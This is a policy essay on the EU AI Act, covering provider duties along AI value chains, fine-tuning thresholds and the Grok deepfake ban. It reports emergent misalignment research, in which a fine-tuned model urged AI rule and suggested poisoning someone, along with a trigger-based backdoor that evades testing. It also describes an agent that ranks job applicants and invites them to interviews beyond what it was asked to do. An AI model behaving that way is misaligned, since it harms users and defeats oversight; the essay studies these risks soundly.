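The hotel group and the model company would also answer to different regulators. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, since the amendments, most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. A hotel group that builds on someone else's model remains under a national authority. That authority would have the rejected applicant's complaint but not the model company's file.

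### Information that has to pass through the vendor

The hotel group has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the model company, but the group may have no dealings with the model company. The arrangement is the same when Microsoft offers its Copilot assistant using a model from OpenAI, an example from Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and each supplier, so on its face the group also needs to sign an agreement with the model company.

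Schnurr thinks this is unworkable in longer chains, since a firm can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify. He recommends that each company instead inform the next one in the chain, so the model company would inform the vendor and the vendor would inform the group. He would also limit the duties in Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system.

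The practical argument is a good one, but as Schnurr acknowledges, Article 25(4) leaves largely unspecified what the model company would then owe the vendor, so its obligations would depend on the contract between them. If the model company knows about the fault and the contract doesn't require it to pass the information on, the hotel group may never hear of it.

Schnurr also suggests what suppliers could share to help with each of the high-risk provider's duties. For risk management, they could share the risks they have identified, what they did about them and how much they tested. For accuracy, they could share how performance varies between settings and what might make it worse. For serious incidents, they could report those in other systems that use the same model. This last suggestion would be particularly useful here, because if a bank noticed that its own hiring tool preferred the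 model's prose, the model company could warn the hotel group before it rejected anyone.

The bank's discovery would reach the group only if the supplier volunteered it. Schnurr distinguishes between "push", where the supplier sends information unprompted, and "pull", where the customer asks for it. He recommends that agreements combine the two, because a customer can't ask about something it doesn't know exists. But he also thinks suppliers should be able to decline requests that aren't tied to a specific legal duty, so that they don't face too many broad or speculative ones. The supplier might therefore decline to answer a fairly speculative question like "Have you noticed anything odd about how it reads CVs?", even though the answer would have helped the group.

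### Forbidding high-risk use

The vendor owes the group no cooperation or documentation under Article 25(2) if it clearly specified in advance that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, but CERRE notes that it is still unclear what form such a restriction must take, where it must appear, and whether the vendor must back it up with technical safeguards.

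The restriction does not stop the hotel group from becoming a provider. If the group ignores or never reads it, the group still has all the same duties and must perform them without the vendor's help. The vendor may not notice, since a company that serves thousands of customers through an API can see little of what they are building. The Act also does not appear to require the group to tell the vendor that it has changed the purpose.

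The vendor has an incentive to include this sentence. It loses nothing unless customers leave, and it no longer has a duty to report known failure modes, the part of Article 25(2) most likely to reveal a risk the group had missed. The prohibition would protect applicants if the vendor enforced it, for instance by having the assistant refuse to rank them, but if everybody ignores it, applicants are left with a tool whose legal provider knows less about it than the vendor does.

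Article 25(4) has no equivalent opt-out. CERRE considers it unclear whether a vendor that has forbidden high-risk use could still owe help as a supplier when a customer builds the vendor's system into a high-risk one. Schnurr proposes that a clear prohibition should normally exempt the vendor from Article 25(4) too, unless the vendor marketed its product for high-risk uses or knew about the use and accepted it. This exception would cover the most cynical cases, but the proposal is still generous to suppliers, and the wording of Article 25(4) does not require it.

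Articles 53 and 55 have no such opt-out either, so a model company must document its model even if it forbids customers to use it for hiring.

### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties bind the hotel group yet. They were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

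The delay covers the whole part of the Act that contains Article 25, so it also postpones the vendor's duty to cooperate. Articles 53 and 55 have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The model company therefore already has to answer to a regulator for its documentation, but until December 2027 the hotel group has no high-risk duties for the tool it has built. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, apply in the meantime.

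The hotel group may avoid the high-risk obligations for longer. A high-risk system lawfully in use before the relevant date can stay in use without new obligations under the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. A group that launches its tool in November 2027 could therefore be in a better legal position than one that spends the winter testing and launches in January.

The Commission must issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification, according to *Article 96* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It promised both sets in a notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Schnurr hopes the guidelines will resolve many of the difficulties in his other examples.

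### Staff who use an assistant informally

In one of CERRE's variations, the company gives every employee a general assistant instead of building a hiring tool. HR staff start using it to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. They still rank the candidates themselves.

It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider has stated in its materials. The purpose of the hotel group's program was obvious from its instructions to the assistant. Here no one has written such instructions, and it is hard to say when a few employees' habits "modify" a purpose that another company has stated.

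A summary can also decide who gets the job. If the assistant leaves out a candidate's two years as a night manager, the person ranking the candidates won't know about that experience. But CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. It also gives the example of university teachers who use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then mark the students' work by hand. Few people would expect this use to require a conformity assessment.

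The company's clearest duty in this case is only to support AI literacy among its staff. Article 4 requires this, but since the amendments it expressly does not require companies to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A sensible company would ask whether its HR department has started using the assistant to compare candidates, but no one in the company has to find out.

### A new model inside the same tool

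In another variation, the company buys a finished hiring system that has passed its conformity assessment. The seller then replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, which noticeably changes the accuracy of the rankings.

The legal test is whether the change is a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider had assessed. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, and anyone other than the provider who makes one becomes the new provider under Article 25(1)(b).

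In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system for ranking outside applicants, then uses it to judge its own employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes would very likely make the retailer the provider. Other examples are less clear, such as retraining the system on the past year's applications or lowering the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted.

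If the provider planned for new models in its original assessment and set limits on how far the results could change, a replacement that stays within those limits may not count as a substantial modification. Providers therefore have some choice over how broadly to write the assessment. A broad assessment saves work later, but it also lets a provider approve a model that nobody has trained yet. The limits would have to catch faults that nobody had thought of when the provider set them.

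The hotel group is the provider of the hiring tool, but its vendor controls the model. Suppose the vendor switches to a model with a much stronger preference for its own writing. On a literal reading of Article 25(1)(b), the vendor is a third party that has substantially modified a high-risk system, which would make it the system's new provider. A vendor that had forbidden high-risk use would probably object that it had only updated an office assistant and did not know the hiring tool existed. The Act does not clearly resolve this. If a new model counts as a significant change in design, the switch might also end the group's exemption for older systems without the group knowing that anything had changed.

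CERRE adds that many small updates can together amount to a large change. It suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments to check whether a series of updates has added up to a substantial modification, even if no single update did. The extra paperwork seems worthwhile for a tool that decides who gets an interview, particularly as the provider may have made none of the updates.

### Approved systems that fail together

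Another of CERRE's cases takes place in a hospital, where four AI systems from different companies have each passed their own assessment. The first gives each patient a score for how risky an operation would be. The second uses this score when advising on anaesthetic doses. The third monitors patients after surgery and raises an alarm if they deteriorate, using a more sensitive threshold for those the first system rated high-risk. The fourth uses the third system's output to help allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

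The company behind the first system then updates it with data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The company had declared this kind of change in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the other systems were tuned to the old scores. A patient the old version would have rated high-risk might now get a lower score, and so a less sensitive alarm. The alarm system may then fail to detect that the patient is getting worse, even though nobody has changed it.

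The Act requires each provider to monitor its system after release, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The hospital, as deployer, must monitor all four systems in use. If one seems to present a risk, the hospital must inform the providers and the authorities and suspend that system. If a patient suffers serious harm, the provider of the system involved must report and investigate the incident.

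CERRE cannot say where the substantial modification would be, if there is one, or how to divide responsibility for the combination between the four companies and whoever connected their systems. Only the hospital can see the whole arrangement, and its IT department probably built it. That is a reason to make the hospital responsible for testing the systems together after each update. But this testing is not much use if the first company doesn't tell the hospital that the scores now mean something different, and the company may see no reason to report what it considers an improvement.

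The same thing could happen to the hotel group if it fed its rankings into a second company's interview scheduler. The scheduler might be set to invite everyone who scored above 70. After a new model gives higher scores to everyone who used it to write their CV, that threshold would select a different group of people, even though both products still work as designed.

### An agent that starts hiring

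In the last variation, a vendor gives its general assistant the ability to plan, use other software and act on its own. A hotel manager asks it to "sort out the staffing gaps in August", expecting it to rearrange some shifts. The assistant checks the rota, finds that the front desk is four people short, ranks the recent job applications and sends interview invitations to the top six applicants.

If the hotel group had built a tool to do this, the tool would clearly be high-risk. But Article 25(1)(c) applies to someone who modifies the intended purpose of a system, and here neither the vendor nor the manager decided to use AI for recruitment. CERRE considers the provision poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The Commission's draft guidelines, as Arthur Cox describes them, might well class the agent as high-risk because its linked actions serve a high-risk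 purpose. That classification would not establish which company has to do the conformity assessment, or how anyone could have done it before the agent opened the folder.

The vendor should arguably be responsible, because it added the new abilities and could have made the agent stop and ask before ranking anyone. So, arguably, should the hotel group, which gave the agent access to the applications and could have withheld it. Both could have foreseen that an agent with access to personnel files might do personnel work, even if neither could have predicted this request. The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse covers use outside the intended purpose that results from foreseeable "human behaviour or interaction with other systems", which nearly describes what happened. But the duty to manage foreseeable misuse belongs to the provider of a high-risk system, so it cannot be used to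 identify that provider.

If the agent also looked up the applicants with an online search service, that service might be another supplier under Article 25(4). Schnurr points out that a written agreement is hardly feasible when the connection exists only while the agent is running. The search company would not know it had become part of a recruitment process, and the manager would not know either until the invitations went out.

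## A small fine-tune that changes the whole model

The hotel group became a provider by giving an office assistant a new purpose, without changing the model inside it. When a firm retrains the model itself, the European Commission instead looks mainly at how much computing power the retraining took, and expects a significant change in the model only when the amount is very large. In February 2025, five months before the Commission published this test, researchers reported that a small amount of retraining could make a model give malicious answers on subjects that weren't in the retraining data.

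### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues wanted to study a model that writes insecure code, which hackers can exploit. They put together 6,000 examples, each pairing an ordinary request, such as for a function that copies a file, with an answer that contained a security flaw. No label or comment pointed out the flaws. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that they used the examples to fine-tune several models, including GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time.

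The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as the team had intended. But when asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs should rule the world, and it advised a user who had had enough of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The team called this "emergent misalignment" because the model had started to act against people's interests in areas the fine-tuning did not cover.

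The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a set of 48. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is probably the better guide because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the team fixed the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards for their interesting results. At a rate of 5.9 per cent, a firm that tried a dozen such questions would have about an even chance of seeing no malicious answers.

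GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, showed the effect less often, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code. The team also found the effect in open models.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes comparisons that helped narrow down the cause. The model behaved normally when the researchers kept the requests but replaced the answers with secure code. It also behaved normally when they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The insecure code caused the problem only when the user had not asked for it. The amount of data also mattered, since 500 different examples had little effect.

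The team also compared the model with a "jailbroken" one, fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often, yet gave more malicious answers to harmless questions. It refused to provide a recipe for napalm, so a firm that tested it with that request would have concluded that the safeguards still worked.

Betley told Quanta Magazine that the discovery was "like a totally accidental finding". Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and the researchers rated the real ones highly surprising. This is about as close as AI research comes to *Doughty*, the molten salt bath case, where nobody in the industry knew of the danger until an accident revealed it.

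But people did know that fine-tuning could make a model less safe. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) described an experiment in which fine-tuning on 10 examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even harmless data weakened them somewhat. In 2024, a firm could have foreseen that its fine-tuned model might agree to a dangerous request, but it could hardly have foreseen that the model would suggest, unprompted, poisoning someone. As with the boiler, the result in court could depend on how broadly the judge described the harm. Since February 2025, a firm would find it harder to plead ignorance even of the harm as narrowly described.

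### What seems to cause it

Researchers at OpenAI soon found the same problem outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, the model's first suggestion for making money quickly was to rob a bank. Training on the matching sets of correct advice did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously absurd advice.

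They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct patterns. One pattern, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, had become more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer.

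Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. A careless or hostile character is more likely to write insecure code, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens that character, along with its other habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other patterns also grow weaker, and that restoring some of them can realign the model.

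If this is right, both companies contribute to the harm. The original developer trained a model that can imitate a villain, and the downstream modifier unintentionally made it act like one.

The effect is less consistent than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both training runs. Those two models had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the behaviour highly sensitive to small features of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), why such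 narrow training has such broad effects is still an open question.

Because of this irregularity, a firm that fine-tunes a model can't tell from the data alone whether the result will be safe. The software firm in the boiler case trained its model on years of repair requests. Suppose some of the old replies contained poor safety advice. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-4o became misaligned when a quarter of its health examples were subtly wrong, but with code it took three quarters. These results don't show how much bad boiler advice would have the same effect.

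### Who could have noticed

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer who fine-tunes a model through the API chooses the model, the examples and the training settings, then uploads the examples. OpenAI runs the training and returns a name that the customer's software can use to call the new model. OpenAI can therefore inspect the data and test or withdraw the new model, but the customer knows what the data means and where the model will be used.

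The guide advises customers to set aside some of their examples before training and test the new model on them. This is a sensible way to check whether the model has learned the task. In Betley's experiment, the test would have shown that the model wrote the expected kind of code, but it would not have revealed the model's responses about antifreeze.

A cloud host can do more. Microsoft scans customers' training data for harmful content and rejects data above a set severity. It also tests the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Its sample rejection message lists three types of harm: hate and fairness, self-harm, and violence. A file-copying function with a security flaw contains none of these. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI warn that incorrect data that looks innocuous may get past such filters. Testing the fine-tuned model is more likely to catch the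 problem, provided that the test includes ordinary questions as well as requests for something forbidden.

OpenAI's researchers also have a more sensitive method, which measures activity inside the model. When 5 per cent of the training data was bad, the villainous pattern in GPT-4o was already clearly more active, although the model gave no malicious answers in their standard test. They suggest using such patterns as an early warning. But customers who use the model through an API can't see its internal activity, so only OpenAI could give the warning.

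Schreiber and Goldstein found a simpler precaution, which is to stop training early. Their models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping early prevented the misalignment in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. It worked much less well for medical advice, where the skill and the misalignment developed together. Stopping early also requires copies of the model saved during training. OpenAI saves one only after each full pass through the data, so training that consists of a single pass produces no intermediate copy. For GPT-4o, the researchers instead made each training step much smaller, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment. They want API providers to give customers intermediate copies and tools for monitoring alignment.

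With open weights, the modifier has all of this. It can save a copy at any time, examine the model's internal activity and compare it with the original. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) presents a method for monitoring for the problem during training and tests it on four open models. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a check for companies that receive a model someone else has fine-tuned. The company runs a standard set of prompts, measures the internal change and compares it with models known to be clean or misaligned. The paper's estimate of how often the check would miss a misaligned model applies only to training similar to the insecure-code experiment.

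But the modifier is also the only company in a position to notice the misalignment, and it may be a small firm whose staff have never heard of sparse autoencoders. If somebody does notice, the repair takes little data. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore the misaligned GPT-4o.

Someone could deliberately defeat testing in either arrangement. Betley's team trained one version of the model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. Without the trigger the model behaved normally, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

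OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026. Existing customers have until 6 January 2027 to start new training, according to an email quoted in a forum thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of GPT-4o to existing customers, under an extension that davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. Some firms will presumably turn to open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without going through a provider.

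### The Commission's one-third rule

The AI Act provides for the possibility that fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but does not specify when whoever fine-tunes it becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidance, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

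A modifier often can't find out that figure, because many developers keep it secret. If it can't estimate the figure either, it uses a fixed threshold: a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose from 10²³ FLOP and presumes that it has systemic risk from 10²⁵. Most such models exceed those levels, so a modifier that doesn't know the true figure will usually face a lower threshold than one that does, and could in principle become a provider only because the developer kept the figure secret.

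The new provider's duties cover only its own modification. It must document what it changed, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. For other models, the new provider would have to document its tests, but these duties don't explicitly require it to look for malicious answers.

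When the original provider trains its model further, before or after release, the Commission regards the result as the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, emphasises that the one-third threshold applies only to other companies. If OpenAI fine-tuned its own model on 6,000 insecure examples, it would have to keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, assess what had changed. A customer that did the same fine-tuning would acquire none of these duties.

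The Commission writes in a footnote that who counts as the modifier depends on the case, and that an important factor may be who controls the model's weights, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API". When a customer fine-tunes a model on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI controls the weights throughout, so it might count as the modifier. The result would then still be OpenAI's model, and OpenAI would have to manage its risks even though it did not choose the data. With open weights, whoever fine-tunes the model controls their own copy, so this factor would not make the original developer responsible.

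The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has promised to review them when experience or changes in technology make that necessary. The Commission's download page gives their publication date as 18 July 2025.

### Working out the threshold

For common types of language model, the guidelines estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. One of their worked examples is a model, which they don't name, with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens:

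6 × 1.54 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 1.66 × 10²³ FLOP

A third of this is about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Now suppose that someone fine-tunes the model on 6,000 examples like Betley's, passing through them once. If each example is 500 tokens long, which is only an assumption, that makes 3 million tokens:

6 × 1.54 billion × 3 million ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

This is about 1/2,000,000 of the threshold. If the examples were ten times as long and the modifier trained on them ten times, it would still be only about 1/20,000.

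The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out and only the amount of text matters. To become a provider under this test, the modifier would have to train the model on 6 trillion tokens, or 12 billion examples of that length.

The compute for fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o is harder to calculate. Schreiber and Goldstein use an outside estimate that the model has 200 billion parameters, which would put the same fine-tune at roughly 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A customer relying on the fixed thresholds would be about 900,000 times below the threshold for models with systemic risk and 9,000 times below the other.

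### What computing power cannot measure

The Commission set the threshold so high because it wants a number that companies can calculate easily, and it argues that a modification of this size will probably involve enough new data to make the duties on copyright and data summaries worthwhile. Using a fraction of the original compute treats modifiers of large and small models alike. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the criterion now, but expects more to do so as companies spend more on them. In its FAQ, it adds that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

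That last reason has some merit. If every firm that fine-tuned a model on its customer emails became a model provider, the AI Office would receive a great many documents about small fine-tunes.

Another of the Commission's arguments fits the experiment badly. It thinks a modifier who exceeds the threshold should take on the duties for systemic risk because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change that risk. This makes sense for a company that continues training a model on trillions of tokens. But it is a poor reason for leaving out small modifications unless their effects are easier to foresee, and specialists found the effects of fine-tuning on 6,000 examples highly surprising.

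Lowering the threshold would not solve this. Betley's team trained one model on insecure code and another on secure code, using the same requests and about the same amount of computing power, and only the first became misaligned. Any threshold low enough to cover the first model would also cover the second, and so would apply to nearly every firm that fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose.

The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could in theory find that a much smaller modification had made a significant difference. Its FAQ leaves little room for this, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. The underlying test, which covers changes in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, also fits this case poorly. The insecure-code model did not become more general or more capable. The original could presumably have described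 poisoned muffins too, but the fine-tuned model suggested them more readily. A misaligned assistant at one software firm would probably not count as a systemic risk either, even if it did serious harm to the firm's customers.

### Testing the modified model instead

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping a compute threshold but adding "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification introduces or increases a risk. They borrow an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how serious they are, how often they might occur and how easy they are to detect. The original developer would test the model in general settings, and the modifier would test its version in the setting where it will be used.

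This would catch many modifications that the one-third rule misses, such as a small fine-tune that turns a general assistant into a source of medical advice. Whether it would have caught emergent misalignment depends on how people applied it. In January 2025, a team listing the likely consequences of training on insecure code would have expected the model to write insecure code. If the team had then tested the model only on programming, it would have missed the broader misalignment. Asking the model a wider range of questions before and after fine-tuning could have revealed the change even if nobody had predicted it.

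Hacker and Holweg also suggest using the unmodified model for comparison after something has gone wrong. If both versions are asked the same question and only the modified one gives a harmful answer, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification. In Betley's experiment, the fault would then lie with whoever supplied the insecure code. This seems harsher for a firm that didn't know its old repair records contained bad advice, since the villainous character was already in the model before the firm fine-tuned it. Hacker and Holweg make an exception where the developer has failed to warn about a known limitation. OpenAI has known about this one since at least June 2025, when its researchers published their study, so a customer who fine-tuned one of its models after that without being warned would have a stronger case that OpenAI should share the blame.

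## Grok's sexualised images and the EU ban on such systems

In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, produce sexualised images of real people. This kind of harm had been familiar for years, unlike emergent misalignment, which surprised even specialists. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and had bought X in March 2025, so a single corporate group trained the model, added the feature and ran the site where the images appeared. There was no long value chain along which companies could lose track of the risk. The EU has since banned some AI systems that make such images, and the ban refers to correcting misuse after it is reported.

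### What happened on X

X introduced picture editing with Grok in late December 2025, according to Seck and Maier's *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026). A user could supply a photograph of a real person and describe the change in a few words. Many users asked Grok to undress women and girls, and shared the results on X. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that some images showed children in sexualised positions or suffering physical harm.

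*How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reports, without giving a source, that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour by early January. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000, based on research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. "At least" is too firm, because the Center projected its total from a sample and counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, not all of which would meet a legal definition of abuse material.

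At the start of January, X responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it (quoted in Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The comparison leaves out the company's role, because someone who uploads an illegal image already has it, whereas here X's own product made it.

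Later that month, X declared "zero tolerance" for sexualised deepfakes and introduced restrictions, according to The News' *EU lawmakers back ban on sexualised AI deepfakes*. By May it was blocking images of real people in "revealing clothing" in some countries and had limited the feature to paying subscribers. In June, Soares (2026) wrote in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

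### What the companies knew

Apps that undress people in photographs already existed, and Apple's App Store had at one time hosted two of the best known, DeepNude and ClothOff. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, also expressly lists gender-based violence among the systemic risks that very large platforms must assess. Platforms must carry out these assessments every year and, as Seck and Maier point out, before they introduce new features.

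X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle found that the reports' sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with age checks and children's access to the site. They contained much less on protecting children who had never used X but whose photographs were on it.

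Seck and Maier conclude from the large number of sexualised images Grok produced that X more than likely did no good-faith risk assessment before the launch. A careful assessment can be wrong, but it is hard to see how one could have missed this risk in a picture-editing tool on a social network.

xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a named executive to own each systemic risk. But the Code leaves developers to decide whether sexual images made without consent count as a systemic risk. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

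So the harm could have been anticipated, and it would be odd if everybody except X and xAI had known about it. Either nobody in the group had the job of dealing with the risk, or somebody accepted it. The public evidence about the period before the launch fits both explanations. The tiny team and the missing assessment suggest that nobody had really taken on the job, although the DSA had given it to X. Vergnolle believes that the companies removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, which would mean that they accepted the risk.

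January is easier to judge than December. X had issued a statement about what users were doing with Grok, so by then it knew about the risk, and it accepted that risk by keeping the feature running.

### What the regulators did

The European Commission told X to keep its internal documents on the matter until the end of the year, according to Stiripesurse's *Nudification blocks*. Those documents could show whether anyone made a decision about the risk before the launch. The Commission also opened an investigation under the DSA in January, which was still pending when Vergnolle's article appeared on 3 December 2026. X also faced an investigation under EU data protection law.

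In the UK, the online safety regulator Ofcom began investigating X in January and published an update on the Grok investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026). The regulator can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and two days later demanded by letter that the company stop creating and distributing such images.

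### How far Grok prompted the ban

The ban is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which also postponed the rules on hiring tools. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, the Commission proposed the regulation on 19 November 2025. X introduced the editing feature about a month later. MediaLaws' *The EU Parliament Plenary adopts text to amend the Digital Omnibus* lists the ban among the changes that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) made to the proposal.

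About 50 MEPs asked the Commission for a ban in January. Among national governments, France and Spain championed a ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package unless it included one. On 10 March the Council added a ban to its position. The next day, the Commission confirmed in a letter to an MEP that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* credits this letter with providing the political impetus for the ban, but by the article's own dates, the Council had changed its position a day earlier.

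Seck and Maier attribute the ban to the Grok episode, and the order of events supports them. But the regulation doesn't mention Grok. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, refer to the spread of "nudification" applications in general. That spread was already a problem before December 2025 and might have led to a ban eventually. The Grok episode probably explains the timing, and why lawmakers added a new prohibition to a package meant to make the AI Act easier to comply with.

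### What the ban covers

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has contained two new prohibitions, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) summarises. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

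Neither prohibits a system just because it can produce such material. A provider breaks the rules by releasing a system in one of two situations. The simpler one is when the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, as with an app advertised as a way to undress people.

The other situation has three conditions, all of which must be met. The system's design, training, capabilities or features must make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Users must be able to get it without significant technical modification. And the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct observed or reported misuse.

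According to recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and giving people a way to report abuse. Since a sufficient reduction is enough, a single prohibited image does not prove that the provider broke the law. Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares that "this is not a strict prohibition."

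The rule on intended purpose would have been enough to stop the specialised apps. The other rule suits a general-purpose product like Grok, which made these images because nobody had adequately prevented it. Users were producing thousands of sexualised images an hour, so xAI could hardly have called the outcome unforeseeable or a fluke.

Even so, the ban would have missed many of the images Grok made. Seck and Maier warned in March that the drafts might not cover many of them, such as those of women in bikinis, and the final text still excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. A woman who found a picture of herself in a bikini under her own post would have to rely on a different law.

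### Providers, open weights and deployers

Under Recital 12, providers should do the most when they keep effective control of a system, "for instance through a platform or a web interface". Their safeguards could include tracking and reporting misuse, within the limits of privacy law. xAI had such control, since it could change Grok for every user at once.

With open weights, the provider can't do this. The AI Act exempts open-source systems from many of its rules but not from Article 5, so the provider still needs adequate safeguards at release. After that, recital 12 requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, for example as an open-source release. The provider could publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one. Nobody has to do anything about the copies already on other people's computers, unless those people use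 them for a prohibited purpose or offer them to others.

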